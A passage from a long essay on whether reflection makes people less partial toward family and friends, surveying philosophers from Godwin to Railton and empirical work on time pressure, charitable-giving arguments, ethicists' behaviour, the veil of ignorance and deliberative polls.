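An impartialist could answer that people can see reasons that don't exist. Someone who values a saint's bone sees it as a reason to go on pilgrimage, but he may be wrong about the bone. Scheffler's argument doesn't rule out a similar error about love, but it does make such an error very hard to accept, because Anna would have to conclude that friendship, marriage and parenthood are not worth valuing for themselves.

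Scheffler's view also has built-in limits. A relationship gives people reasons only if they have good reason to value it, so a boy who belongs to a violent gang may owe its other members nothing. Scheffler also took seriously the objection that special responsibilities can be unfair to outsiders. For example, when wealthy families help one another's children into good jobs, people who already benefit from having rich friends gain a further advantage, and everybody else falls further behind. Even if a friend's needs give us extra reasons, Scheffler's argument doesn't establish how strong those reasons are compared with a stranger's claim to life-saving medicine.

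### Impartial reasons for partial love

When Godwin weighed one good deed against a lifelong habit, he anticipated a compromise that R. M. Hare developed in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge, perfect reasoning and no bias toward itself, who could work out the impartially best act in every situation. Humans can't do this, because we are short of time and information and easily persuade ourselves that whatever suits us is for the best. Hare concluded that we should usually follow simple habits and feelings, and use impartial reasoning to decide which ones to cultivate. Parental love would be among them, he argued, because if mothers cared equally about every child in the world, responsibility for each child would be spread so thinly that children would get worse care than they do now.

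Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) examines how someone might live with this compromise. One husband, John, explains his kindness to his wife by saying that people should help where they are well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. She might well be hurt to hear it. Another husband, Juan, helps his wife Linda because he loves her. He gives a further reason only when a friend presses him about all the misery in the world. He says that the world is a better place for having relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have one while constantly asking who needed help most.

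Juan still has an impartial standard, because he would change how he lived if he came to think it morally indefensible. But he doesn't apply the standard to each decision. In one of Railton's examples, Juan and Linda live in different cities, and he pays for an extra trip to see her when she is depressed, although giving the fare to Oxfam would do more good. Railton accepted that the trip might be the wrong act. It could still be best for Juan to be the kind of person who makes it, since a man who could easily stay away might do less good over his life.

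Critics object that this defends partiality for the wrong reason. Suppose researchers found that children did just as well with rotating teams of professional carers, and that parents freed from childcare gave far more to strangers. Hare's archangel would then recommend weaker parental love. Anna would probably think the archangel had missed the point, since she believes she owes her son care because of what he is to her, whether or not it is efficient. Railton has a partial answer. A woman may love her job for its own sake and still be ready to resign if she learned that her factory was poisoning a river. Similarly, Juan's love can be conditional on an impartial standard without being *based* on it. This explains how his feelings can be genuine, but on Railton's theory the justification for having them is still impartial benefit.

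Hare's case for partial habits rests largely on human ignorance and self-deception, which ideal reflection is supposed to remove. The closer Anna came to being an archangel, the less she would need the habits. But some of the value of love doesn't depend on human limitations. Children want parents who love them in particular, and perfect information would not change that. An idealized Anna who accepted Hare's view might therefore keep her love for her son but lose her other reasons for favouring him, such as knowing his needs better than those of a child abroad.

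### Four of Anna's concerns

The arguments conflict much more over some kinds of partiality than others. They would affect four of Anna's concerns roughly as follows, though few of these philosophers discussed exactly these cases.

| Argument | Nursing her son through a fever | Saving him instead of two strangers | Leaving him fifty million dollars | Favouring her compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
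| Mohist inclusive care | Leave alone | Unclear | Limit | Limit |
| Godwin in 1793 | Leave alone, as a duty | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Godwin in 1801 | Leave alone | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| Singer's demand for consistency | Leave alone | Leave alone, if other parents may do the same | Leave alone, if other parents may do the same | Leave alone, if foreigners may do the same |
| Singer's equal consideration of interests | Leave alone, as a means to the general good | Remove | Remove | Remove |
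| Williams's ground projects | Leave alone | Leave alone | No defence | No defence for most people |
| Scheffler's valued relationships | Leave alone | Leave alone or limit | Limit | Depends on whether the tie is worth valuing |
| Hare's and Railton's compromise | Leave alone | Leave the love alone, even if the act is wrong | Limit | Limit |

Wolf's argument would let Anna keep all four concerns, but only because she may reasonably choose not to be as moral as possible.

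Nobody in this debate wants Anna to leave a feverish child alone. The question of whether she should leave him her fortune is nearly as easy to settle, because the main defences of partiality concern love and relationships, and she can love her son fully without making him rich for life. Only the demand for consistency would permit her to leave him everything, and it gives her no positive reason to. Partiality toward compatriots has weaker support than partiality toward family, since she has no personal relationship with most compatriots.

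Philosophers still disagree most about the rescue. To conclude that she should lose all inclination to save her son first, Anna has to accept that a relationship can never be a basic reason for anything. Godwin assumed this, and Singer's argument for it relies on a challenge that he also has trouble answering for his own principle. Unless someone finds a better argument, a careful person could keep rejecting the claim indefinitely. Unlimited favouritism would be much harder to defend, and even Mencius and Scheffler did not support it.

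## Do people become less selfish or partial when they think, argue and deliberate?

If careful people could go on rejecting strict impartiality indefinitely, we can't work out from the arguments alone what reflection would do to Anna. Researchers have tested the effects of brief reflection on real people. They have made participants decide slowly instead of quickly, given them moral arguments to read, asked them to choose without knowing which of the people affected they would be, and brought them together for a weekend to discuss public policy. Most of these experiments measured what people did with small sums of money or which opinions they agreed with, and hardly any measured how strongly people felt inclined to favor themselves or their families.

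### Ten seconds to decide

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), a set of ten studies using economic games, that rushing people made them more generous. If selfishness were an impulse that thinking holds in check, rushing people should have made them less generous.

In one of these games, four strangers each receive $4 and decide how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar she puts in. If all four put in everything, each ends up with $8. But if one player keeps her $4 while the others put in everything, she ends up with $10 and they get $6 each. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that people who decided within ten seconds contributed 67% of their money on average, while slower people contributed 53%.

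Rand and his colleagues explained this by habit. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so they learn to cooperate without thinking. When they have time to think, they notice that this game is anonymous and happens only once, and that they will do better by keeping their money. If that is right, reflection makes people more selfish, at least when nobody can find out.

People who decide quickly may differ in other ways from people who decide slowly, so the researchers also told some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. About 66% of those told to hurry missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. The original analysis had excluded such people. If slow deciders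 tend to be less generous, excluding everyone who missed the deadline removes many of them from the hurried group but keeps them in the waiting group, so the hurried group will look more generous even if hurrying has no effect.

The table shows how much more the hurried group contributed, in percentage points.

| People included | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.31 | 10.37 |
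| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |

The effect disappeared in the replication when everyone was included. This comparison is fairer, but it could still miss a real effect because most of the people told to hurry didn't. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, more participants kept to the time limits, and time pressure raised contributions by 7.44 points in one version of the experiment. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 15.10, so chance could explain the difference. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reported that time pressure reduced cooperation. Its participants also had to read the instructions under time pressure, so they had no chance to think beforehand. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* reported no significant effect, and its data rule out an effect larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

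Across 82 cooperation experiments with 29,315 participants, encouraging people to rely on intuition raised contributions by 2.2 percentage points on average. That result depends on six experiments that told people to follow emotion rather than reason, which some participants may have taken as a hint to be generous. Without those six, the difference is about one point and is not statistically significant. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 50,000 participants. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020) also found no overall effect in dictator games, where players have no strategic reason to give.

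Deliberation could change particular kinds of people even if its average effect is near zero. *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* reported that people with a generous disposition cooperated less the longer they took to decide, while selfish people's cooperation was unrelated to their speed. This is a correlation, but if extra thought did cause the change, it would make generous people behave more like selfish ones.

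All the players in these games are strangers, so the games barely test partiality. Capraro, Everett and Earp come closer in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, a study of moral judgement that separates two parts of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. One part is a willingness to harm one person to save several, and the other is helping people impartially, however distant they are. Encouraging people to rely on intuition instead of deliberation made them less willing to accept the harm, but did not make them less impartial about helping. If ordinary people reached impartial views mainly by overriding their intuitions, this encouragement should have weakened those views. But the prompt was brief, and the study measured what people judged to be right, not what they would give up.

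### Arguments for giving money away

A moral argument might give people something new to think about, which ten more seconds does not. Around 2015 Christopher McVey, a philosophy graduate student, began testing whether arguments make people more charitable. His collaborator Eric Schwitzgebel described the results in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022). Participants read one of several texts, then learned that they had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity.

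One text gave an argument in the style of Peter Singer that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without giving up anything nearly as important, and that neither distance nor citizenship weakens this duty. Another told the true story of Mamtha, a ten-year-old Indian girl whose family a charity had helped free from forced labour in a sand mine. A control group read part of a school physics textbook. People who read the argument gave about $4, the same as the control group. People who read Mamtha's story gave about $1 more, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference. The argument didn't improve people's stated attitudes to charity either.

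Later research found more evidence that arguments can increase charitable giving. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reported four experiments in which every story and some of the arguments raised giving by about $1. The effect seemed to depend on how absorbed readers became in the text.

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, offered Americans a chance to win $100 and asked how much of it they would donate to fight global poverty. Some participants read an argument that started from the common belief that we should save a child drowning in front of us. It then made the case that distant children matter just as much, and that we feel less for them because our ancestors lived in small groups that distrusted outsiders. Among the 975 people analyzed, all of whom passed checks on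 their attention and speed, those who read the argument promised $41.83 on average, compared with $45.51 for those who read an emotional appeal about a single child and $35.66 for those who read no appeal.

The evidence that the argument helped is weak. The result was significant only in a test that ignored the possibility that the argument reduced giving, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. Readers also showed little sign of changing their minds about morality. After deciding what to give, participants rated their moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty. The average was 3.34 for those who had read the argument and 3.28 for those who had read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who read the argument felt no closer to the children either. If the argument did raise donations, it probably reminded people of a duty they already accepted,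 or made them feel that the researchers expected them to give. Lindauer and colleagues responded to the second possibility by saying that charities want people to feel they are being asked. That is a fair answer for a fundraiser, but people who give because they were asked have not become less selfish.

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for the most effective argument, banning stories and vivid descriptions. Singer and Matthew Lindauer won with a short passage about trachoma, an eye infection, partly reprinted in *Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. They wrote that $25 can prevent someone from going blind, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They argued that the suffering of children in poor countries surely matters at least a thousandth as much.

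Anna can accept this argument and remain almost as partial as before. Suppose she would pay $25,000 to save her son's sight. If she gives a foreign child's sight one five-hundredth of that weight, saving it is worth $50 to her, twice what it costs. Respondents to the global survey on dividing $1,000 weighted a close person's welfare only about 1.7 times as heavily as a stranger's on average, so nearly all of them could accept the argument without becoming more impartial. People learn from it how cheaply they can help, which has more to do with saturation than with reflection changing their values.

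*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* describes two larger tests of the contest entries. In the first, 2,161 people read either one of five promising arguments or a control text, and the arguments raised giving by about $1 out of a possible $10. In the second, 8,982 people each read one of 90 arguments. Arguments worked better when they mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve, or stressed that a small sacrifice could do great good. The less effective features included saying that all people are equivalent and appealing to the reader's own interest.

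Schwitzgebel had published a simpler and more tentative analysis of the second test in *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024). Appeals to equality did best, with average donations of $3.99 compared with $3.39 for the other arguments, but only four of the 90 arguments were of this type. Six others followed a pattern that Schwitzgebel takes from Mencius, starting with the reader's concern for someone close and then pointing out that distant people are similar in the ways that matter. These averaged $3.85, compared with $3.38 for the rest. The most successful single argument, which raised $4.88, was adapted from the one about the drowning child and our ancestors' distrust of outsiders. If this pattern holds up, Mencius was a better guide than the Mohists to what moves people, since the effective arguments drew on partial love without requiring readers to give it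 up.

An argument can also persuade people without correcting a mistake. Guy Kahane's objection to evolutionary arguments may be sound, but readers of a one-page appeal never saw it. The contest rewarded only arguments for giving, and one that rewarded arguments for keeping the money might have lowered donations by just as much. People who kept reflecting would encounter arguments on both sides.

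These experiments also don't show that any change lasts. Participants made one decision, within minutes of reading the text, about money they would probably never receive. A philosophy teacher commenting on Schwitzgebel's analysis said that several students had started giving to charity after reading Singer, but that those he followed up with had stopped after the semester ended.

### Professional ethicists

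Professors of ethics have spent years studying these arguments and the objections to them. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 151 professors of other subjects about their moral views and behaviour. The questions covered charity, eating meat, voting and keeping in touch with one's mother. The ethicists did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any issue.

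The results on charity bear most directly on selfishness. Schwitzgebel reports in a comment under *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* that 4% of the ethicists said they had given nothing in 2008, compared with 10% of the other philosophers and 6% of the professors outside philosophy. Among those who gave, the ethicists gave an average of 3.7% of their income, the other philosophers 2.6%, and the professors outside philosophy 3.6%. Since the ethicists who gave donated a larger share than the other philosophers but about the same share as the professors outside philosophy, the results suggest that studying ethics doesn't make people more generous, unless studying other kinds of philosophy makes them less generous.

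The ethicists did hold stricter views on some questions. About 60% of them thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers, a much smaller gap. The ethicists also had stricter views on charity than the other two groups, but the link between views and giving was weakest among them. Long reflection may have changed their judgements without changing most of their behaviour.

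Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again the ethicists behaved no better on most issues, except that these ethicists had stricter views about eating meat and also reported eating less of it. Moral judgement can evidently affect behaviour, though people who already avoided meat may also have been more likely to take up ethics.

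Neither survey followed people over time, so the ethicists might have started out less generous than their colleagues and improved. Many of them work on questions unrelated to giving, and plenty have concluded, like Williams and Scheffler, that partiality is justified. Those ethicists are acting consistently with their views when they favour their families. The surveys are evidence against the idea that studying ethics reliably makes people much less selfish, but they do not show what would happen to people who accepted impartial conclusions and worked at living by them.

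### Choosing without knowing who you are

John Rawls proposed a way for people to reason impartially without giving up their self-interest. They imagine choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or disabled. Since they can't tell which principles would favour them, they have to consider how each would affect everybody.

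We learn very little about someone's values from a choice made behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose a hospital can save either one patient or two others, and Bob doesn't know which of the three he is. Even if Bob is a complete egoist, he will want the hospital to save the two, because that doubles his own chance of surviving. The more interesting question is what people choose after they learn who they are.

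*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. People first considered a dilemma while imagining that they could turn out to be anyone it affected, then answered an ordinary version of the same dilemma. They were more likely to favour the greater good than people who had skipped the first step. This happened in a medical dilemma, a choice of policy for self-driving cars, and a real decision about whether to give money to a more or a less effective charity. Further experiments suggested that participants were not just repeating their first answer, thinking more about probabilities, or taking other people's perspectives in a general way.

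Veil-of-ignorance reasoning seems to work better when people do it themselves. Eight of the 90 arguments about charity used a veil of ignorance or a similar change of perspective, and they raised about 14 cents less than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers could follow those arguments without deciding what they would want from behind the veil. Huang and her colleagues made people decide that first, so anyone who then chose differently had to contradict an answer they had given a few minutes earlier. But the study tested people only on the dilemma they had just thought about, so we don't know whether they would have been more impartial about a different problem the next day.

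In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues looked at whether people keep to their choices when doing so costs them money. They argue for having people choose without knowing their own circumstances because this rules out self-interested reasoning. In five studies, 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. In a game version, players gathered wood from fields that were richer for some players than for others. The assistant could follow a principle that raised the group's total harvest the most, or one that put the worst-off player first. People who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did, and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness.

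The players then learned their positions and chose again. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their original principle, even when switching would have benefited them. This is some of the best experimental evidence for the restraint hypothesis, because many players accepted a rule that cost them something even though they still wanted to win. But the cost was small and fell on the players themselves. Anna might accept a fair rule that cost her a few dollars and still break one that put her son in danger.

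People who set self-interest aside must still choose which impartial principle to follow, and the two sets of experiments favoured different ones. Huang's participants moved toward helping the largest number, while Weidinger's moved toward helping whoever had least. These results do not contradict each other, because the two groups chose between different options. But they match an old disagreement between Rawls, who thought that people behind the veil would protect the worst-off, and the economist John Harsanyi, who used a similar device to argue for the highest average welfare.

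### A weekend of discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin invented the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a better chance to consider it. The organisers invite a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, and put them in small moderated groups, which draw up questions for experts with opposing views. The discussions last a day or two, and participants answer the same survey before and after. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) presented these events as real experiments that could take the place of thought experiments such as the veil of ignorance. Unlike people behind the veil, the participants know who they are and what they stand to lose.

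Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked at whether opinions at these events changed in a common direction. They collected 65 survey statements on which opinion had shifted significantly, from polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated each statement on several scales. One scale measured how cosmopolitan the statement was, meaning how far it looked beyond national borders and favoured cooperation with other societies. The researchers then checked whether support had grown more for statements with higher ratings.

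Support tended to grow for the more cosmopolitan statements, but the correlation was only 0.21, so cosmopolitanism accounted for about 4% of the variation in how opinion moved. Evidence of a shift toward equality was weaker (0.17), and there was essentially no shift to the left or right (0.02). The sample excluded every statement on which opinion had not changed significantly, so it shows the direction of opinion changes but not how often they happen.

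Deliberation may have changed what participants believed about the world more than what they cared about. The correlation with cosmopolitanism was higher, at 0.43, among the 25 statements of fact. One of these was that free trade creates jobs because it lets a country sell more goods abroad. A nationalist could come to believe this over a weekend and support free trade only to help her compatriots. Her opinions would then look more cosmopolitan, even though she cared no more about foreigners than before.

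A later event, in 2009, shows the same difficulty. A random sample of citizens from all 27 member states of the European Union deliberated for a weekend in groups of mixed nationality. Their opinions shifted on a wide range of questions, while those of a control group did not. The participants became somewhat more open to immigration and slightly more willing to act against climate change. They had learned more about the issues, but they had also spent two days talking to people from other countries. If meeting foreigners caused the shift, a weekend of discussion among compatriots might not have had the same effect, and solitary reflection might have had none.

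Group pressure is a less likely explanation. In 21 Deliberative Polls, the small groups showed no strong tendency to become more uniform or more extreme, or to move toward the views of their socially advantaged members. *Changing hats* (Hughes and Pollard, 2014), a review of how deliberation affects citizens, concluded that people's own thinking is likely to change their opinions as much as discussion does. It also found that people are more likely to change their minds about issues they have not already considered. Most parents have thought for years about what they owe their children, but few voters have thought much about trade policy, so we should expect a weekend of deliberation to change views on parental duties less than views on trade.

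Even a genuine shift in values might not bring people closer together. If everyone at a poll became one point more favourable to foreign aid on a ten-point scale, the average would rise, but the most and least generous participants would disagree as much as before. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring whether deliberation keeps participants in the same order or reshuffles them, and applied this to two online polls with 6,342 and 1,529 people across 32 countries. Reshuffling would mean that people's starting positions are a poor guide to where they end up. But people converge only if the gaps between them shrink, which can happen with or without reshuffling.

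### From minutes to idealized reflection

Idealized reflection could last for decades and would correct errors that nobody notices in an afternoon. A student who can't follow a proof after ten minutes may accept it after a month, so the finding that ten extra seconds of thought didn't make people more or less generous is almost no evidence about what a lifetime of thought would do. The positive results are also hard to extrapolate. If one argument adds a dollar to a donation, a hundred arguments might add much more, or readers might tire of them after the first few.

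The extrapolation would be safer if longer reflection had produced larger effects. The ethicists had reflected longest of anyone in these studies, yet they gave about as much as professors outside philosophy. The Tibetan monastics had also studied for years, and they were less willing than other groups to give up a life-saving medicine. Neither group entered its profession at random, so these comparisons do not prove that long reflection has no effect. But they do not show the growing effect we would expect if a few minutes of argument had started people moving steadily toward impartiality.

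The direction of change also depended on what people were given to think about. The veil of ignorance made people more impartial within minutes. Mamtha's story made them more generous, and a bare argument about duty often had no effect. This fits David Velleman's objection to Brandt's test, that the outcome may depend on the form in which people consider the facts. For instance, stories about particular children could strengthen concern for the child in the story at the expense of others. To predict what people would value after reflection, we would need to know how they would reflect, or to find that many different ways of reflecting lead to the same values.

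None of these experiments tested the kind of partiality that philosophers find hardest to dismiss. The donation studies made people choose between themselves and strangers, and the polls were about public policy. A more direct test would have parents divide real money between their own child's future and the more urgent needs of other children. They would do this before and after several months of studying the best arguments on each side, and again a year later. The test should also record how strongly the parents still felt drawn to their own child, to distinguish fading from restraint and saturation.

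## Would people choose to become more impartial?

Some parents would refuse to join an experiment like that because it might weaken their attachment to their own child. Such refusals also affect what a person's idealized values would be. If Anna decides for herself what to read, whom to trust and when to stop reflecting, she could prevent any loss of her special concern for her son that she saw coming. She might still lose it by accident, as people lose touch with old friends.

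*Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) reviews research showing that about 60% of young adults across many countries want to change their personality, and that their goals predict how they later change. So the changes people want are some guide to how they will change.

### What people want to improve

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people, who knew the participants well, answered the same questions about them. Participants were less interested in changing moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This remained true after Sun and Goodwin adjusted for how much of each trait people already had. *When deciding how to improve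 our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that, in one group of participants, 48% put becoming less anxious among their top three goals and 44% becoming less depressed, but only 9% chose becoming more compassionate and 3% becoming more moral in general. The people who knew the participants also gave moral improvement a low priority, so participants' vanity about their own morals cannot fully explain the result.

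Gander and Wagner found a similar pattern when they asked 2,792 German speakers and 6,787 English speakers about 24 strengths of character. On average, people wanted more of all 24, but their desire for more kindness, fairness and honesty was weaker than average. About a third of the German speakers went on to receive training based on the strengths they most wanted to increase, so their answers had consequences. Self-regulation attracted 16% and zest 14%, while kindness attracted 1% and fairness less than 1%. Random choice would have given each strength about 4%. The German speakers had signed up for a programme that promised to make them happier, which may have influenced their choices, but the English speakers had not, and their goals were much the same.

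*What's In It for Me?*, published in 2025, used four studies in Britain to test several explanations for why people avoid moral goals. Participants thought that becoming more moral would make their lives better, but they expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and their goals. A belief that moral traits are harder to change did not explain the avoidance. Participants also saw fewer moral faults in themselves than other faults. Most people's high opinion of their own morals is well documented. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* cites a sample of 187,957 people in 11 European countries, who thought that words like "faithful" and "honest" described them better than words like "clever" and "wise".

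None of these studies asked about impartiality. A man who wants to be more compassionate may be thinking of his wife, and could become so without caring more about strangers. People can also give moral improvement a low priority without opposing it. Perhaps they deal with their anxiety first and would turn to their morals once they felt better. Gander and Wagner's results only weakly support this idea. Happier English speakers were somewhat keener to become more honest and humble, but happier German speakers were not, and happier people in neither group were clearly keener to become kinder or fairer.

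### A pill for kindness

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people in four studies whether they would take drugs to enhance their own abilities and traits. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits from least to most fundamental, as participants saw them, starting with reflexes and rote memory and ending with empathy and kindness. Participants were therefore least willing to take the drugs that would most affect how they treated other people. Their most common worry was losing their authenticity. Thinking that a drug was morally acceptable made people want it to be legal, but did not make them more willing to take it.

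Readers of Overcoming Bias, a blog by the economist Robin Hanson, suggested other explanations. One was that asking for a kindness pill means admitting that you are unkind. Another reader had at first imagined a pill that would make them kinder in every encounter, even when they were already kind enough, but liked the idea of becoming better at noticing when kindness was called for. Reflection is supposed to work more like the second kind of change, so people may be less reluctant to change by thinking than by taking a drug.

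The reluctance also depended on how Riis and colleagues described the drugs. When an advertisement presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested, and they no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits. So people's willingness to change depends partly on what they consider their real self. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe research in which adults thought that other people's "true selves" were morally good. Anna might welcome the loss of her partiality as a return to herself if she believed that deep down she cared about every child equally, but she would feel she was losing herself if she believed that deep down she was a devoted mother.

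### How people judge those who help strangers instead of relatives

Most people seem to side with the devoted mother. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) had Americans read short stories and rate the characters. In one story, John sees a stranger and a cousin he has not seen for years moving into his building, and he helps only one of them carry her furniture. In the first study, with 209 participants, characters who chose the relative scored 5.35 out of 7 for moral goodness, and those who chose the stranger scored 4.91. In a later study, 305 participants also judged that characters who chose the relative had done more to fulfil an obligation.

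The participants did not object to helping strangers. When only one person needed help, characters who helped a stranger scored slightly higher than those who helped a relative (6.27 against 6.07), presumably because they owed the stranger less. The difference was too small to show up in every study, but it appeared when McManus and colleagues combined all five. Even characters who passed over a relative to help a stranger scored above the middle of the scale. People apparently see partiality as a duty, but in small matters like moving furniture, they do not think badly of someone who neglects it to help a stranger.

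The stakes were higher in *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018), a set of four studies with 2,086 participants. In one dilemma, a woman can spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. In another, a grandmother who has won $2,000 can pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. In the first study, 63% of the 192 participants thought the woman should help her relative. The table shows how they rated women who made each choice, out of 7.

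| Rating | Helped her relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Everett's participants thought the two choices equally moral but did not want to marry the woman who bought the mosquito nets. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017), however, reports three studies in which people rated someone who acted impartially as less moral than someone who favoured a relative, largely because they inferred that the impartial person lacked empathy. A fourth study suggested that people will approve of neglecting a relationship if there is a strong enough reason. Everett's participants may have seen flooded homes and malaria as strong enough reasons.

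Both research teams found that people want impartiality in public roles. In the last study by McManus and colleagues, one character was a professor who had time to meet only one of two students who had emailed her, a stranger and her cousin's daughter. Participants now thought better of characters who chose the stranger. Everett's participants also preferred the impartial woman as a political leader, though not as a friend or spouse.

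These preferences fit the restraint hypothesis well, because people who hold them want others to be loving at home and fair in public office. They also serve those people's interests, since anyone would benefit from a loyal spouse and an incorruptible mayor. Everett and colleagues suspect that this kind of self-interest helps explain why most people are not strict impartialists, because those who put their friends and partners first are more likely to be chosen as friends and partners. Someone considering full impartiality would have to think about what it might do to her marriage. The people closest to altruistic kidney donors did not report worse relationships, so a fear of harming her marriage might be too pessimistic, but it could still put her off.

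Not everyone feels this way. *Impartial Beneficence Trade-Offs* (Ragelis, 2026) found in two large British studies that people who believe everyone's well-being matters equally are more willing to help a stranger instead of a friend when the stranger's need is greater. But even a convinced impartialist can make exceptions. McManus and colleagues give the example of Peter Singer, who gives away 40% of his income. When his mother had Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed, and remarked that "it is different when it's your mother".

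### Refusing to follow your reflective self

Singer already accepted the impartial argument when he made his exception. The person in Forethought's birthday-present example only predicts that she would accept it after countless years of thought, and buys her partner the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would be at least as resistant. Some would find the idea of reflecting on what is ultimately good confusing or senseless, some would assume that their views would not change, and others would see their reflective self as an alien creature they did not want to become. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but it fits the evidence on fundamental traits.

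Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect some people to accept reflection only if it cannot change certain beliefs. They compare this to politicians choosing advisers who share their outlook and can tell them how to pursue it, but not whether it is wrong. Anna could ask a team of philosophers how to be a better mother while forbidding them to question whether she should put her son first. Even if her reflective self came back to explain, an argument that would persuade her after a million years may not persuade her after an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

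Such a refusal is not necessarily irrational, because a prediction that you will change your mind is not always a reason to change it now. Suppose a tolerant man takes a job in a town where everyone despises immigrants, and he knows that after ten years there he would probably despise them too. That gives him no reason to start despising them now. But if he knew he would later learn that his accountant was stealing from him, he should act at once. The cases differ because he trusts only the process that would lead to the second belief. The birthday present is harder to classify, because the person expects to find that she cannot justify giving her partner special importance. Godwin would have called that a discovery, while Susan Wolf could say that love does not need such a justification.

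### Which way of reflecting counts?

One way to settle the matter is to say that Anna should value whatever she would value after ideal reflection. This idea appeals to many anti-realists because it still allows a person's present values to be mistaken. For example, if a man about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly pictured the lives it could save, then by this standard buying the piano would be a mistake.

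Joe Carlsmith found the idea attractive but doubted that anyone could say which way of reflecting is ideal without relying on the values in question. In one of his examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Reading it looks like brainwashing to her now, but afterwards she would call it an insight. The facts about the book do not determine which description is right. The same problem would arise for Anna with a book that made parents stop favouring their own children.

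Even if Anna insisted only on full information, which seems neutral, she would still have to decide how to weigh her son against a stranger, and her values might depend on the order in which she learned things. A being that knew everything would also be very unlike her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and cannot explain their appeal to anyone less intelligent. The actual Carlsmith might reasonably prefer a world of happy puppies to one filled with those patterns.

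If Anna instead uses whatever method she favours now, her current values influence the result from the start. She may distrust any method that would end her love for her son, and so choose one that protects it. If that choice were a mistake, she could never find out. Letting her ideal self choose the method would be circular, since she needs a method to work out who her ideal self is. Relying on whether she would approve of the method afterwards would not help either, because a thoroughly brainwashed person approves of the brainwashing.

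Moorhouse and MacAskill note that anyone who reflects has to make further choices, such as how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple theories, and how far from her starting point she is willing to go. These choices could easily decide whether partiality survives. "Everyone counts equally" is simpler than any list of special duties to children, friends and neighbours. Anna would therefore lean toward impartiality if she preferred simple theories, but back toward favouring her son if she trusted her strongest intuitions.

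Some results are still better than others. Carlsmith allows that many methods of reflection might lead to similar values, and that a person can learn something from the conclusions they share even if the rest differ. Hardly any plausible method would lead someone to spend his life eating bricks. Most plausible versions of Anna would probably also agree about her son's fifty million dollars, though perhaps not about whom to rescue.

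### When people do defer

People often defer to what they would think if they knew more. A man who is about to drink petrol because he believes it is gin will be grateful to anyone who stops him. People wait until morning to send angry letters because they expect to have better judgement then. Very few people would want to protect all their current preferences from better information. So the person who buys the birthday present probably does not reject reflection in general, and might well follow her reflective self's advice about her career or her diet.

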